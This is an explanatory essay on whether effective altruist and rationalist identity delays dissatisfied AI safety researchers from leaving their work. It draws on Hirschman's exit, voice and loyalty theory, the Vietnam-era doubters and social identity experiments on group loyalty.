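# Effective altruist and rationalist identity as loyalty that delays exit from AI safety work

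## Exit, voice and loyalty, and the communities around AI safety

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence. It grew up alongside the effective altruist and rationalist communities, and many people in the field still belong to one or both. They often know one another socially, and some live together.

A researcher in Berkeley might join a safety nonprofit because she thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe within her lifetime, and five years later no longer believe it. Her housemates all work on the problem, and so do most of the friends she would normally ask for advice about changing jobs. She could resign, try to persuade her colleagues that they are wrong, or keep working and say nothing. The question is whether her ties to these people keep her in the job longer than she would otherwise stay and, if so, whether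 she argues or keeps quiet while she is there.

No published study seems to have measured whether effective altruist or rationalist identity makes AI safety staff slower to leave. The evidence is indirect and consists of a theory of how people behave in declining organisations, experiments on group membership, surveys of effective altruists, and the public record of those who protested or resigned.

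### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for her situation come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving a group, job or field out of dissatisfaction, so a researcher who moves away to look after a parent has not exited in this sense. Voice means trying to change a group by complaint, argument or protest, from inside or outside. According to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short teaching summary of the book, exit can also improve a group, because departures signal that something is wrong, while voice is often harder and more stressful.

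Loyalty is an attachment to a group that makes a dissatisfied member less willing to leave it. This definition simplifies Hirschman's account, but it is enough to separate loyalty from switching costs, which are whatever a person loses by leaving, regardless of how they feel about the group. The Berkeley researcher faces a switching cost if she stays because she could not afford the rent anywhere else, even if she dislikes her housemates, whereas she is loyal if she stays because leaving would feel like deserting them. An outsider who knows only that she still has the job cannot tell which reason keeps her there. If she stays and keeps her disagreement to herself, which is called silent staying, the outsider also cannot tell whether she has doubts.

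### How the two communities shaped the field

The rationalist community is the social and intellectual circle that grew around the website LessWrong, and it is strongest in Berkeley. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the field's social structure, modern work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, grew from Yudkowsky's writing. Many prominent researchers say they were drawn in by that writing, which includes a very long Harry Potter fan fiction about clear thinking.

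A few academics developed the ideas further. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on the subject at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. The same year, a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophical worry into five technical problems that machine learning researchers could work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats this step as the start of the field's research agenda. Most academics stayed away, so for years the people who took the problem seriously mostly had only one another to talk to about it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently academics had written the subject off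 as "very fringe".

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and put them into practice. It began as a small community concerned largely with causes such as malaria nets and deworming programmes. Over time, many members concluded that existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, deserved at least as much attention, and that advanced AI was among the largest of these risks. The movement brought money and recruits to AI safety.

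*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) opens with an imaginary recruit's path, which they say approximates a real one. A computer science undergraduate joins a student group and reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The student finds online forums about the future of AI, decides to make a career of reducing its risks, and ends up at a company that builds large language models, reading papers from the same forums in the evenings. Someone who takes this path joins the community first and chooses the career because of it, so resigning is different from leaving an ordinary employer.

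Ahmed and colleagues also observed close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation in the community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on these findings to warn about intellectual monoculture. Other scholars have criticised the ties to EA and rationalism more sharply. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), these critics held that the ties fostered ideological sameness and shut out people outside the in-group. The critics were mainly worried about the quality of the ideas, but the reliance on reputation also matters for loyalty. Where colleagues judge one another largely by trust, a person who falls out with the community may lose professional standing as well as friends.

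### How much the communities and the field still overlap

The overlap is clearest in funding. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, so most nonprofits in the field depend on donors who worry about advanced AI, and those donors very often have strong ties to EA. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer found that it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. EA-aligned donors also fund much of the training that brings new researchers into the field. Staff move within the same network. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of frontier AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of EA.

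Transformer's reporter adds that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without a handful of close friends, coworkers and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. This is a journalist's impression, not a count, but the reporter is well placed to know because Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

Surveys give firmer numbers, but they sample effective altruists rather than AI safety researchers. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 EA Survey, which had about 1,850 respondents. Around 70% rated the risks from AI as a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global health and poverty, and the most engaged members rated AI more highly than the rest. So a typical committed effective altruist cares about AI safety, but this doesn't show that a typical AI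 safety researcher is an effective altruist. There seems to be no reliable count of how many are.

Many probably are not. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that the field grew from about 400 full-time staff in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. If that is roughly right, well over half of the posts in 2025 did not exist three years earlier. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold over three years, and university computer science departments that once ignored the subject now have plenty of students for it. The field has also broadened into areas such as technical AI governance. Somebody who entered it in 2025 could have become interested through the news rather than through these communities.

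People inside EA describe the change in similar terms. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, the head of the web programme at 80,000 Hours treats effective altruists, rationalists and the professional AI safety community as three separate groups with some overlap. One colleague, commenting anonymously on the draft, thought people no longer need EA as a reason to work on AI safety, but expected this to be true only for a short time. Another observed that many of the people most excited about the work had still come through EA.

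Some people who now belong to neither community used to belong to one. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only people working on AI safety. The piece argues against this trend and gives no figures for it. If the observation is even partly right, a survey that asks AI safety staff whether they are effective altruists will miss people who have dropped the label but still have friends in the community. Loyalty to EA or the rationalists can affect only part of the field. The size of that part is unknown, but it is probably larger in Berkeley and among people who joined before 2022.

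### Two kinds of doubter

Here, a doubter is someone in an AI safety role who has come to disbelieve either the risk estimates or the strategy that the role is based on, which are two very different changes of mind.

The Berkeley researcher thinks catastrophe is much less likely than her colleagues say, and it is hard to judge how unusual this makes her. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports on interviews with 17 experts in the field about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many of them held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from ours. But the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided than an outsider might infer. This suggests that a researcher can question the standard views and remain a respected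 member of the field. It is weaker evidence that someone who thinks the work is no longer needed can do the same, because an expert can reject the takeover scenario and still believe that AI is very dangerous in some other way.

The other kind of doubter thinks the danger is real and that their employer is making it worse. Leaders of AI companies commonly argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should build it before careless ones do. A safety researcher may accept this argument on joining and reject it later. One commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a post on the main EA online forum, saw the same disagreement between EA and the AI company Anthropic. The commenter wrote that people on the AI safety side of EA want to debate whether it is safe even to attempt artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), whereas Anthropic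 and its backers "have obviously picked a side".

People at different organisations also disagree over strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models, "misguided", and has attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. This is a fairly blunt use of voice, but Hendrycks runs a separate organisation, and a junior researcher on an interpretability team would risk more by saying the same thing.

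Loyalty may well act differently on the two. The researcher who doubts the risk has lost a belief her friends share. If she acts on her doubt, she will probably leave the field, and her friends may take her departure as a judgment on their own careers. She may also feel little moral pressure to leave, because if no catastrophe is coming, her work at worst wastes time and donors' money without hurting anyone. She therefore seems likely to be tempted to stay and keep her doubts to herself.

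A researcher who thinks their employer is making things worse still shares the group's central belief, and could move to a nonprofit or a campaign without giving it up. Commitment to the cause is then a reason to resign, even if attachment to colleagues is a reason to stay. Friendship aside, the researcher could also reasonably argue that if the stakes are as high as everyone says, someone who worries about them should be present when decisions are made. That argument could be sincere, or it could be a rationalization of loyalty. These predictions follow from the definitions, and nobody appears to have tested them on AI safety staff.

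### Four things a person can leave

"Leaving" can mean at least four things. A person can stop calling themselves an effective altruist or a rationalist. They can leave their social circle of friends, housemates and partners. They can resign from their job. Or they can stop working on AI safety entirely.

*You can just leave EA* is an account by someone who gave up the effective altruist label but went on working on the danger from AI. The writer had once worked at Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to the movement, and had wanted EA to be something anyone could take part in, in their own way. As the writer tells it, the movement turned instead towards a handful of careers and technical AI safety, and a small core of people came to decide what counted as effective. The writer stayed "for a long time" to argue for the older version, and describes leaving as the last thing they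 wanted to do. They broke with EA when they moved to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

In Hirschman's terms, the writer used voice for a long time before exiting, and something very like loyalty delayed the exit. This is a single account, written afterwards by someone who wants others to leave too. The writer was also slow to give up membership of a movement, rather than a job in AI safety.

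The other kinds of leaving can also happen separately. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, left that employer but stayed in the field, and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. His move alone is no evidence of doubt, since people change jobs for many reasons. Some people keep all these ties and still call themselves effective altruists. In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, Nanda made a point of writing in April 2025 that he still identified as one, at a time when others in AI safety preferred to call themselves "EA adjacent".

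People can stop calling themselves effective altruists or rationalists without leaving their jobs, and they can resign from an AI company without losing any friends. Researchers who counted either as leaving AI safety would overstate how freely people leave it.

The separation is hardest to maintain when money is involved. *You can just leave EA* says that readers who value the friendships can simply be friends, and those who like the online conversation can simply talk. It is less casual about funding, and concedes that accepting money creates a bond. If an EA-aligned donor funds both a Berkeley researcher's salary and her housemates' salaries, she may be unable to leave her job without disturbing her other ties to the community.

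## How loyalty delays leaving in Hirschman's theory

Hirschman started from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. In the 1960s they kept performing badly despite competition from lorries, even for long-distance freight. An economist would have expected this competition to force them to improve. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about good service had moved to the lorries. Those customers were also the most likely to complain, and the government made up the lost income, so the railways were under little pressure to change.

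Something similar can happen in a charity or a political party. If leaving is easy, the most demanding members tend to go first, and those who remain are less likely to fight over the organisation's faults. Hirschman valued loyalty because it can keep some demanding members inside long enough to be heard.

### How loyalty gives voice time to work

Suppose a charity starts to do worse work and a few members notice. They can move to a similar charity and be better off at once, or they can stay and complain, which helps only if enough other people listen. Complaining is slow because members have to find allies and leaders have to admit a mistake. A member with no attachment to the charity will usually take the certain gain and leave, while a loyal member will put up with the worse work for a while for the chance that the charity recovers.

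Hirschman thought that loyalty also makes people more willing to use voice. Someone attached to an organisation looks for ways to gain influence in it, especially when it seems to be going wrong. Having influence in an organisation also tends to make people fond of it. Even a loyal member with no influence stays because they expect somebody to act. Hirschman used this expectation to distinguish loyalty from blind faith, because a loyal member stays for reasons that can cease to apply.

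In Hirschman's view, loyalty is most useful where it looks least rational. Supporters of a football club that closely resembles its rivals could easily switch, so only their attachment stops them from leaving after a bad season. Where the alternatives are distant or much worse, people stay even without loyalty. This suggests that loyalty could keep a researcher at one safety nonprofit when there are several similar ones. Most people would hesitate to leave the field altogether, loyal or not, because it is a bigger step.

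Loyalty can also do harm. Hirschman compared it to a protective tariff, which gives a young industry time to become efficient but may shelter an inefficient one. Some loyal members don't notice the decline or convince themselves it isn't happening, so they feel no discontent and don't complain. Later researchers used "loyalty" to mean waiting passively for things to improve, whereas Hirschman mostly had active members in mind.

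### A numerical example

In this illustration, whose figures are not Hirschman's, a member rates their organisation's quality at 10 out of 10, then lowers the rating by 1 each year. They could join another organisation worth 7. They leave as soon as staying is no better than leaving, which happens after three years, when their rating has fallen to 7.

Now suppose the member feels a loyalty worth 2 points. Staying is then worth the perceived quality plus 2, so they leave after five years. If leaving would also cost them 1 point, perhaps because they would have to move house, the outside option is really worth only 6 and they leave after six years. With L for loyalty, C for switching costs and t for the number of years, the member leaves when

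10 − t + L = 7 − C, or t = 3 + L + C.

The formula adds loyalty (L) and switching costs (C) together. An outsider who knows everything else about the member and sees them leave after six years can work out that L + C = 3, but can't tell from the delay how much of that is loyalty and how much is switching costs.

In practice the outsider knows much less. Someone might stay for six years because their best alternative is worth only 4, or because they think quality is falling half as fast. The table shows five people who all leave after six years, and when each would leave if somebody else paid all their switching costs.

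| The member's situation | Leaves after | Leaves after, with switching costs paid |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty 2, switching costs 1 | 6 years | 5 years |
| Loyalty 3, no switching costs | 6 years | 6 years |
| No loyalty, switching costs 3 | 6 years | 3 years |
| Neither, but the outside option is worth 4 | 6 years | 6 years |
| Neither, but perceived quality falls by 0.5 a year | 6 years | 6 years |

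If a member's switching costs were covered, one who had been trapped by them would leave and a loyal one would stay. But someone with poor alternatives or only mild dissatisfaction would also stay, so to identify loyalty a researcher would have to ask members what they think of the organisation and what else they could do.

In the same example, delay gives voice time to work. Suppose the member starts complaining after two years, and the leaders take another two years to fix the problems. A member with no loyalty and no switching costs leaves a year before the reform, while a member with loyalty worth 2 is still there to benefit. Switching costs of 2 would keep someone there just as long, but a person who stays only because of the rent has no particular wish to see the organisation recover and may never have complained.

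### Why a loyal member's threat to leave carries weight

In Hirschman's account, a loyal member stays past the point at which someone without loyalty would have left, and complains more forcefully as quality falls. The member then threatens to leave and, if that fails, leaves. The threat is a form of voice whose force comes from the possibility of exit.

People without loyalty seldom threaten to leave. They lose little by leaving and doubt that they could change anything, so they just go. A threat therefore usually comes from a member who finds leaving painful and has already tried everything else. In the numerical example, leaders can infer that perceived quality has dropped to 7 when a member without loyalty leaves, and to 5 when a member with loyalty worth 2 and no switching costs is about to leave. Leaders who know their members can take a loyal member's threat as a sign of more serious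 trouble.

But the threat has to be believable. Hirschman argued that an easy exit makes people less willing to use voice, even though the possibility of exit makes their voice more effective. Political scientists have since modelled this mathematically. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaving is costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a better policy. Voice is the members' capacity to take part in setting that policy, and it earns them a share of what everyone gains when they stay. In the model in Clark, Golder and Golder's *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017), a government listens only to citizens whom it needs and who could really leave.

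If this carries over to workplaces, a safety researcher has the most influence when she is visibly attached to her employer and has good offers elsewhere. The Berkeley researcher whose friends and housing depend on her staying is in a weaker position. Her colleagues can probably guess that she won't leave, so they would learn little from a threat to quit, and making one might damage her standing.

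Members can also withdraw for a time and promise to come back once things change. Hirschman placed this kind of boycott on the border between exit and voice. It suits people who want to pressure an organisation without leaving it for good.

### When joining or leaving is expensive

Some groups demand a great deal from people who want to join, and some punish those who leave. Hirschman argued that these demands and punishments affect protest differently.

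Hirschman's account of severe initiation drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with their actions and tend to adjust the beliefs. People who have suffered to join a group don't want to think they suffered for nothing, so they may overrate it. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that students who had gone through an embarrassing initiation rated a dull discussion group more highly than other students did. This suggests that a severe initiation makes members slower to notice problems in the group.

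But Hirschman expected the effect to reverse once the decline was too obvious to deny. Members who sacrificed a lot to join can then justify the sacrifice by making the group worth it, and may protest harder than those who sacrificed nothing. Hirschman used this to explain why revolutionaries so often turn on one another. Those who sacrificed most for the revolution have the strongest motive to change it again when the result disappoints them. This was a conjecture, and the book included a proposed experiment to test it.

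Many people make sacrifices to enter AI safety, although the field has no formal initiation. They may have left another career or spent years on short grants before finding a job. If Hirschman was right, these people would be slow to develop doubts but unusually vocal once they had them, so their early silence would be poor evidence of how they would behave later.

Penalties for leaving become relevant later. Hirschman's examples ranged from the loss of lifelong friends or a livelihood to the loss of life, and the groups able to impose them included families, nations, criminal gangs and totalitarian parties. Such penalties also protect a group from its members' strongest form of pressure, the threat to leave. Members who fear punishment for leaving will not make that threat, since it may be punished too.

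People who cannot easily leave a group may still complain about it. Most people enter a family or a nation by birth, without any initiation, so cognitive dissonance does not lead them to overrate it. They notice its faults at the usual time and feel entitled to speak because they belong. Hirschman thought that being almost unable to leave such groups could encourage members to use voice. Gangs and totalitarian parties are hard both to join and to leave, and he expected their members to protest late, if at all.

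Some evidence suggests that people who cannot leave complain more, though it comes from a very different setting. *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (Dowding and John, 2008) reports that, in the first round of an online survey about local public services such as schools and health care, people who were locked into a service complained more often than people with outside options. But complaining to a council about a school takes little effort and doesn't put the complainer's friendships at risk. A doubter in a close-knit office could lose some of the things she is staying to keep if she voices her doubts. Having much to lose by leaving might therefore make her stay and keep quiet, even though a parent with no other school to choose would complain.

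### When leaving is no escape

Hirschman pointed out that many organisations produce something their former members cannot get away from, whereas someone who stops buying a bad brand of toothpaste is rid of it. Everybody in a community consumes public goods, such as national defence or the general level of education, whether they want to or not. Organisations can also produce public evils, which people are equally unable to avoid consuming.

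Hirschman's example is a parent considering moving a child from a state school to a private one. The child may get better lessons, but if the most demanding parents leave, the state school may get worse, and the family will still live among the state school's former pupils. A parent who considers this might keep the child in the state school, even for selfish reasons.

The argument requires that the member still care about what the organisation produces after leaving, and that their departure make that output worse. The numerical example can show the effect of the first condition. Suppose the member has no loyalty and no switching costs, but would still feel half of the decline after leaving. The outside option then loses half a point a year, so they leave after six years instead of three. If they would feel all of the decline, leaving never becomes the better choice. Even then, staying slows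 the decline only if the second condition also holds.

Hirschman argued that exit means something different for such a person. They can resign in protest and fight the organisation from outside, so they are choosing whether to use voice from inside or outside, and must judge which would be more effective. He also described a particularly unhappy case, in which the organisation threatens to do more and more damage as it declines. The member then believes more strongly each year that they must stay to prevent the worst, so they find it harder to leave even as the reasons to leave grow stronger.

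This reasoning makes sense only for a doubter who still believes AI is dangerous. If the Berkeley researcher no longer believes that but uses the argument anyway, something else is probably keeping her from leaving.

The public-good argument is also distinct from loyalty, although Hirschman discussed the two together because both lead a dissatisfied member to stay. A person can dislike an organisation and its staff and still think that things would get worse if they left. Concern about the consequences of leaving is therefore another possible cause of delay, alongside attachment and switching costs.

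### The officials who stayed during the Vietnam War

Hirschman's main example of people who stayed for such reasons was the American officials who privately opposed escalating the Vietnam War. He relied on James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of the doubters and described what he called their "domestication".

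When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, the administration encouraged him to become its in-house devil's advocate. His colleagues occasionally asked him to make his case. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and the others because they had given the opposing view a full hearing. The escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed the same treatment, and that it gave him a sense of dignity when his boss called him a "favorite dove".

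Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. An official's effectiveness was a mixture of training, style and connections, and officials could lose it by opposing the wrong policy at the wrong moment. So they gave way on one issue to have influence on the next, and some of the most senior kept quiet to protect their access to power. Resignation was unattractive too, because an American official has no seat in parliament to go back to. Officials who stayed could tell themselves that they might prevent a few bad things.

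Some doubters ended up helping the policy. Because these doubters understood the critics, their superiors assigned them to calm the critics down. One of Thomson's senior colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

Hirschman argued that the doubters had so little effect because once a dissenter has an official role, everyone knows in advance what he will say and can discount it. He thought the officials stayed too long, partly because even slight influence over such a powerful government seemed worth having. Others, and even the official himself, could also mistake his opportunism for public spirit. Hirschman did see a case for keeping doubters inside a dangerous government, where they might be able to prevent a disaster,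 but only if they spoke up when the crisis came.

It is hard to know whether Ball was wrong to stay. He left in the autumn of 1966, and Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Thomson's account is one insider's recollection, published during the war after he had left himself. It is good evidence that clever and well-meaning officials can reason in this way for years, but not of how much of their delay came from the reasoning and how much from the pleasure of being near power.

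### "If I leave, someone less careful replaces me"

Safety staff at AI companies sometimes justify staying in similar terms. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many people he knows in such jobs feel caught, because they think less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

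The replacement argument resembles the public-good argument, since the researcher will live with the results whether or not they stay. But in Hirschman's account a departure makes the organisation worse by removing a critic, whereas in the replacement argument it removes a careful worker, who may never have criticised anything. The replacement argument can therefore justify staying and keeping quiet, while Hirschman's gives a silent member a reason to stay only if they mean to speak up later.

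The strength of the replacement argument depends on who would replace the researcher. Staying makes little difference if the company would hire someone nearly as careful, but a large difference if it would leave the post empty or give the work to someone indifferent to the risk. The researcher also has to count what their work contributes to the company, including the reassurance that outsiders may draw from the existence of a safety team. Someone who stays on these grounds should be able to say what would change their mind, such as a qualified successor or a company decision they could not accept, and if they can't, they may be staying for another reason.

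In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and admitted that he had once believed whatever let him continue work he loved. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently quit Anthropic and described colleagues as resigned to the race and trying only to make their own work as safe as they could.

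Coxon's colleagues, as he described them, sound more like people who have given up on changing the organisation but still hope to limit the damage than like Hirschman's loyal members, who stay because they expect somebody to put things right. Benton left Anthropic to assess AI companies' systems independently at METR, which fits Hirschman's idea of voice from outside.

### Barry's criticism and the replies to it

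The political theorist Brian Barry made the best-known attack on the concept of loyalty in *Review Article* (1974), where he called it an "ad hoc equation-filler". A follower of Hirschman can say that dissatisfied members who leave had little loyalty and that those who stay had a lot. Loyalty then means whatever keeps people in, so nothing that members do could count against the theory.

The numerical example has this weakness if the only evidence is the date someone leaves, because a researcher can always choose a value of L that fits that date. The claim that a doubter has stayed in AI safety out of loyalty to her friends has the same weakness if the only sign of her loyalty is that she is still there.

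Barry also objected that Hirschman had treated two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to protest, as one. Someone who leaves can protest, as Benton did, or say nothing, and so can someone who stays. Hirschman's framework barely accounted for members who know that things are going wrong but stay and keep quiet. This matters for AI safety because loyalty could delay doubters' exit without leading them to protest.

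Later writers tried to make the framework more precise. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty: Analytic and Empirical Developments*, Dowding, John, Mergoupis and colleagues (2000) reviewed thirty years of work and found the results somewhat disappointing, given how perceptive the original idea was. They argued that the scheme is less simple than it looks, and that researchers can test it only if they separate the different kinds of exit, the different kinds of voice and the different bases of loyalty. For citizens, they distinguished moving to another area from switching to a private provider, and complaining alone from campaigning with others. They also criticised earlier work for neglecting public goods and for ignoring time, which matters because people have more reason to complain again, rather than leave, if their earlier complaints worked.

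Dowding and John proposed a behavioural measure of loyalty based on people's ties to a place, such as having grown up there or having friends and family nearby. They left out feelings, which they regarded as unobservable in their data. They expected people with such ties to use voice more and exit less. This measure partly answers Barry, because a researcher can count somebody's ties without knowing whether they will leave. Dowding and John later tested a version of the framework on a panel of British citizens over five years, with loyalty recast as "social investment". Simmons, in *Book Review*, called the result the first thorough empirical study of Hirschman's ideas.

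The behavioural measure has a drawback for studying AI safety work, because it counts loyalty and switching costs together. Dowding and John did not need to separate them, since both make people less likely to leave, but the Berkeley researcher's shared house could be a sign of either. Clark, Golder and Golder dropped attachment from their model altogether. The "loyal" people in it stay and keep quiet because they are powerless to do anything else. This simplifies the mathematics, but "loyal" then means only that a person has no better option.

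### What would make loyalty testable

To meet Barry's objection, researchers would have to measure loyalty before they know who leaves, and by something other than staying. They could ask members how much the group is part of who they are, as psychologists do in experiments on group identification. They would also need separate measures of switching costs, members' opinions of the organisation, and their alternatives. They could then test the theory's prediction that more attached members leave later than others who are equally dissatisfied and have equally good alternatives and equal costs of leaving. If they leave just as soon, loyalty does not delay exit in that group.

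Hirschman's theory predicts that loyal members will delay leaving, complain more than other members who stay, and threaten to leave before they go. A study that found long delays but no extra voice would support the idea that attachment holds people back, but count against Hirschman's hope that it makes them useful critics. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (James and John, 2021), a study of public health services, treats loyalty as something that changes how strongly people's exit options affect their willingness to complain, so loyalty helps explain who complains as well as who stays.

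Changes in switching costs would provide another test. If a funder offered a year's salary to anyone who wanted to leave AI safety, doubters who had stayed for the money should leave sooner, while those who had stayed because of attachment should respond less. The offer would need to have no other conditions and preferably come from someone outside the community. Otherwise, a doubter might refuse it because accepting would feel like publicly breaking with her friends.

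This kind of study would be difficult in such a small field. If AI safety has about 1,100 full-time staff, as McAleese estimated for 2025, and one in twenty became a doubter each year, there would be only 55 new doubters a year to follow. Splitting them into four groups, by high or low loyalty and high or low switching costs, would leave an average of about 14 in each. Many would also hesitate to tell a researcher that they no longer believed in their own work, especially if the researcher knew their colleagues.

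## Why people who identify with a group stay when leaving would pay

Psychologists can answer Barry's objection by measuring how strongly people identify with a group and testing whether this predicts who wants to leave. In the best-known experiments, when leaving a failing group would have paid well, students who identified strongly with the group wanted to stay more than other students did. The experimenters concluded that these students had an unusually high opinion of the group, but that is not quite what Hirschman meant by loyalty.

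### Social identity and how psychologists measure it

The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory at the University of Bristol in the 1970s. It holds that people get part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to. *Social identity theory*, a textbook chapter, lists being a woman, a left-hander or a Barcelona supporter as examples. A supporter can feel miserable when Barcelona loses, even though she only watched, because she thinks of the team as "we".

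People can start to favour a group for very slight reasons. In a set of experiments, Tajfel and his colleagues divided Bristol schoolboys into two groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and asked them to share out money among the other boys. The boys did not know who else was in their group and could not give themselves anything. They still favoured their own group, and sometimes gave it less than they could have in order to widen its lead over the other group.

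The theory also covers what people do when their group compares badly with others. They can leave, which Tajfel called "exit" in a 1975 article, borrowing Hirschman's word. They can try to improve the group's position. Or they can choose a more flattering comparison, as when the staff of a struggling charity take pride in being more sincere than their rivals. This lets people keep a good opinion of a group that has not improved.

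Social identification is how much a person counts membership of a group as part of who they are. Psychologists usually measure it with questionnaires. ScienceForWork's *How an Employer-Employee Identity Discrepancy May be Exhausting Your People*, a summary of a 2021 evidence review, lists two main scales for workplaces. Typical items on one of them, named after the psychologist Fred Mael, cover whether criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult and whether the employee calls it "we" rather than "they". A researcher could easily ask effective altruists the same questions about EA.

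These items are not about leaving, so they avoid Barry's circularity. They are not about rent or salary either, which should help to separate loyalty from switching costs. But a single score can hide mixed feelings. Organisational psychologists use the term "ambivalent identification" for people who identify with some parts of an organisation and reject others. The Berkeley researcher might still say "we" when she talks about her friends and their habit of arguing carefully, but "they" when she talks about their forecasts of catastrophe.

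### The investment game

Van Vugt and Hart (2004), in *Social identity as social glue*, defined group loyalty as staying in a group when a member could do better by leaving, and tested it in three experiments. Students played an investment game in groups. The experimenters then falsely told them that their group was failing and offered them a chance to leave, which paid well for some students and badly for others. Because the experimenters made up the bad news, students who identified strongly with their group could not have stayed just because it was more successful.

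In the first experiment, people who identified strongly with their group expressed a stronger wish to stay than people who identified weakly, and this difference was larger when the offer to leave was attractive than when it was unattractive. The second and third experiments had the same basic result, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

This result is slightly odd, because if loyalty were a fixed bonus for staying, as in the numerical example of delay, it would make strong identifiers keener to stay by the same amount whatever the offer. Perhaps a poor offer tempts hardly anyone, so attachment matters only when the offer is good. A good offer may also have made strong identifiers think about what they liked in the group, or want to show that they couldn't be bought.

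### Why the strong identifiers wanted to stay

Van Vugt and Hart used the second and third experiments to compare three explanations for why people stay. One was that people don't want to admit that what they have already put into the group was a mistake, as in Hirschman's account of severe initiation. By this explanation, an AI safety researcher who had spent years on short grants would stay to avoid admitting that those years were a mistake.

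Another possibility was that people who identify strongly with a group follow a norm against desertion. They might see the group's faults and still think it wrong to abandon the other members. Of the three explanations, this is the closest to the ordinary meaning of loyalty, and it best fits the Berkeley researcher who would feel she was deserting her housemates.

The remaining explanation was that strong identifiers see belonging to the group so positively that the outside offer does not look better to them. If this is right, strong and weak identifiers who think equally well of the group should be about equally keen to stay. Van Vugt and Hart concluded that this explanation fit the results better than past investment or the norm did.

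The setting may have favoured this conclusion. Students who met minutes ago have invested little in the group and have had no time to make promises or do one another favours. Past investment and a sense of duty could matter much more among people who have worked and lived together for years. Identification is also hard to separate from a good opinion of the group, because people who see a group as part of themselves have a motive to think well of it.

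*The Roles Of Ingroup Identification, Prior Commitment, And Group Needs* reports three experiments on how group members react to defectors, in which those who identified more strongly with the group judged defectors more harshly. So a group may well have a norm against desertion even if that norm isn't what keeps strong identifiers there. Someone with little attachment to the group might stay because she expects this disapproval, and her colleagues' identification would then make it harder for her to leave.

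Two other experiments support the idea that identifying with a group protects people's faith in it. In *Sticking to our guns*, Jetten, Webley and colleagues (2006) followed people's commitment to an organisational project that ran into growing trouble over three phases. They led some participants to think of themselves as members of a group and others as individuals. The group members kept supporting the project, including financially, while the individuals lost faith in it and put in less money.

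The researchers in these experiments created the identification themselves, so the results show that identification made belief in the project last longer. In a survey, people might identify with a project because they already believe in it. The project in the experiments also got worse in stages, which is closer to a doubter's experience than a single piece of bad news would be. But participants were deciding whether to keep backing a project, not whether to leave a group of people.

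### Identification may prevent the doubt

Hirschman's loyal member knows that the organisation is getting worse and stays anyway. If Van Vugt and Hart are right, a member who identifies strongly with the group may stay because she doesn't think it has become much worse. She would resemble the member in the numerical example of delay who stays for six years because perceived quality falls half as fast, rather than the one with a loyalty bonus. Hirschman treated loyal members who fail to notice decline as a complication, but the experiments suggest that they could be the typical case.

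This would make the effect of identity on AI safety staff harder to find. If identification stops some people from becoming doubters, a study that recruited only doubters would leave out the people whom identification affects most. The study might find that doubters resign fairly promptly and conclude that identity has little influence, when most of its influence came earlier.

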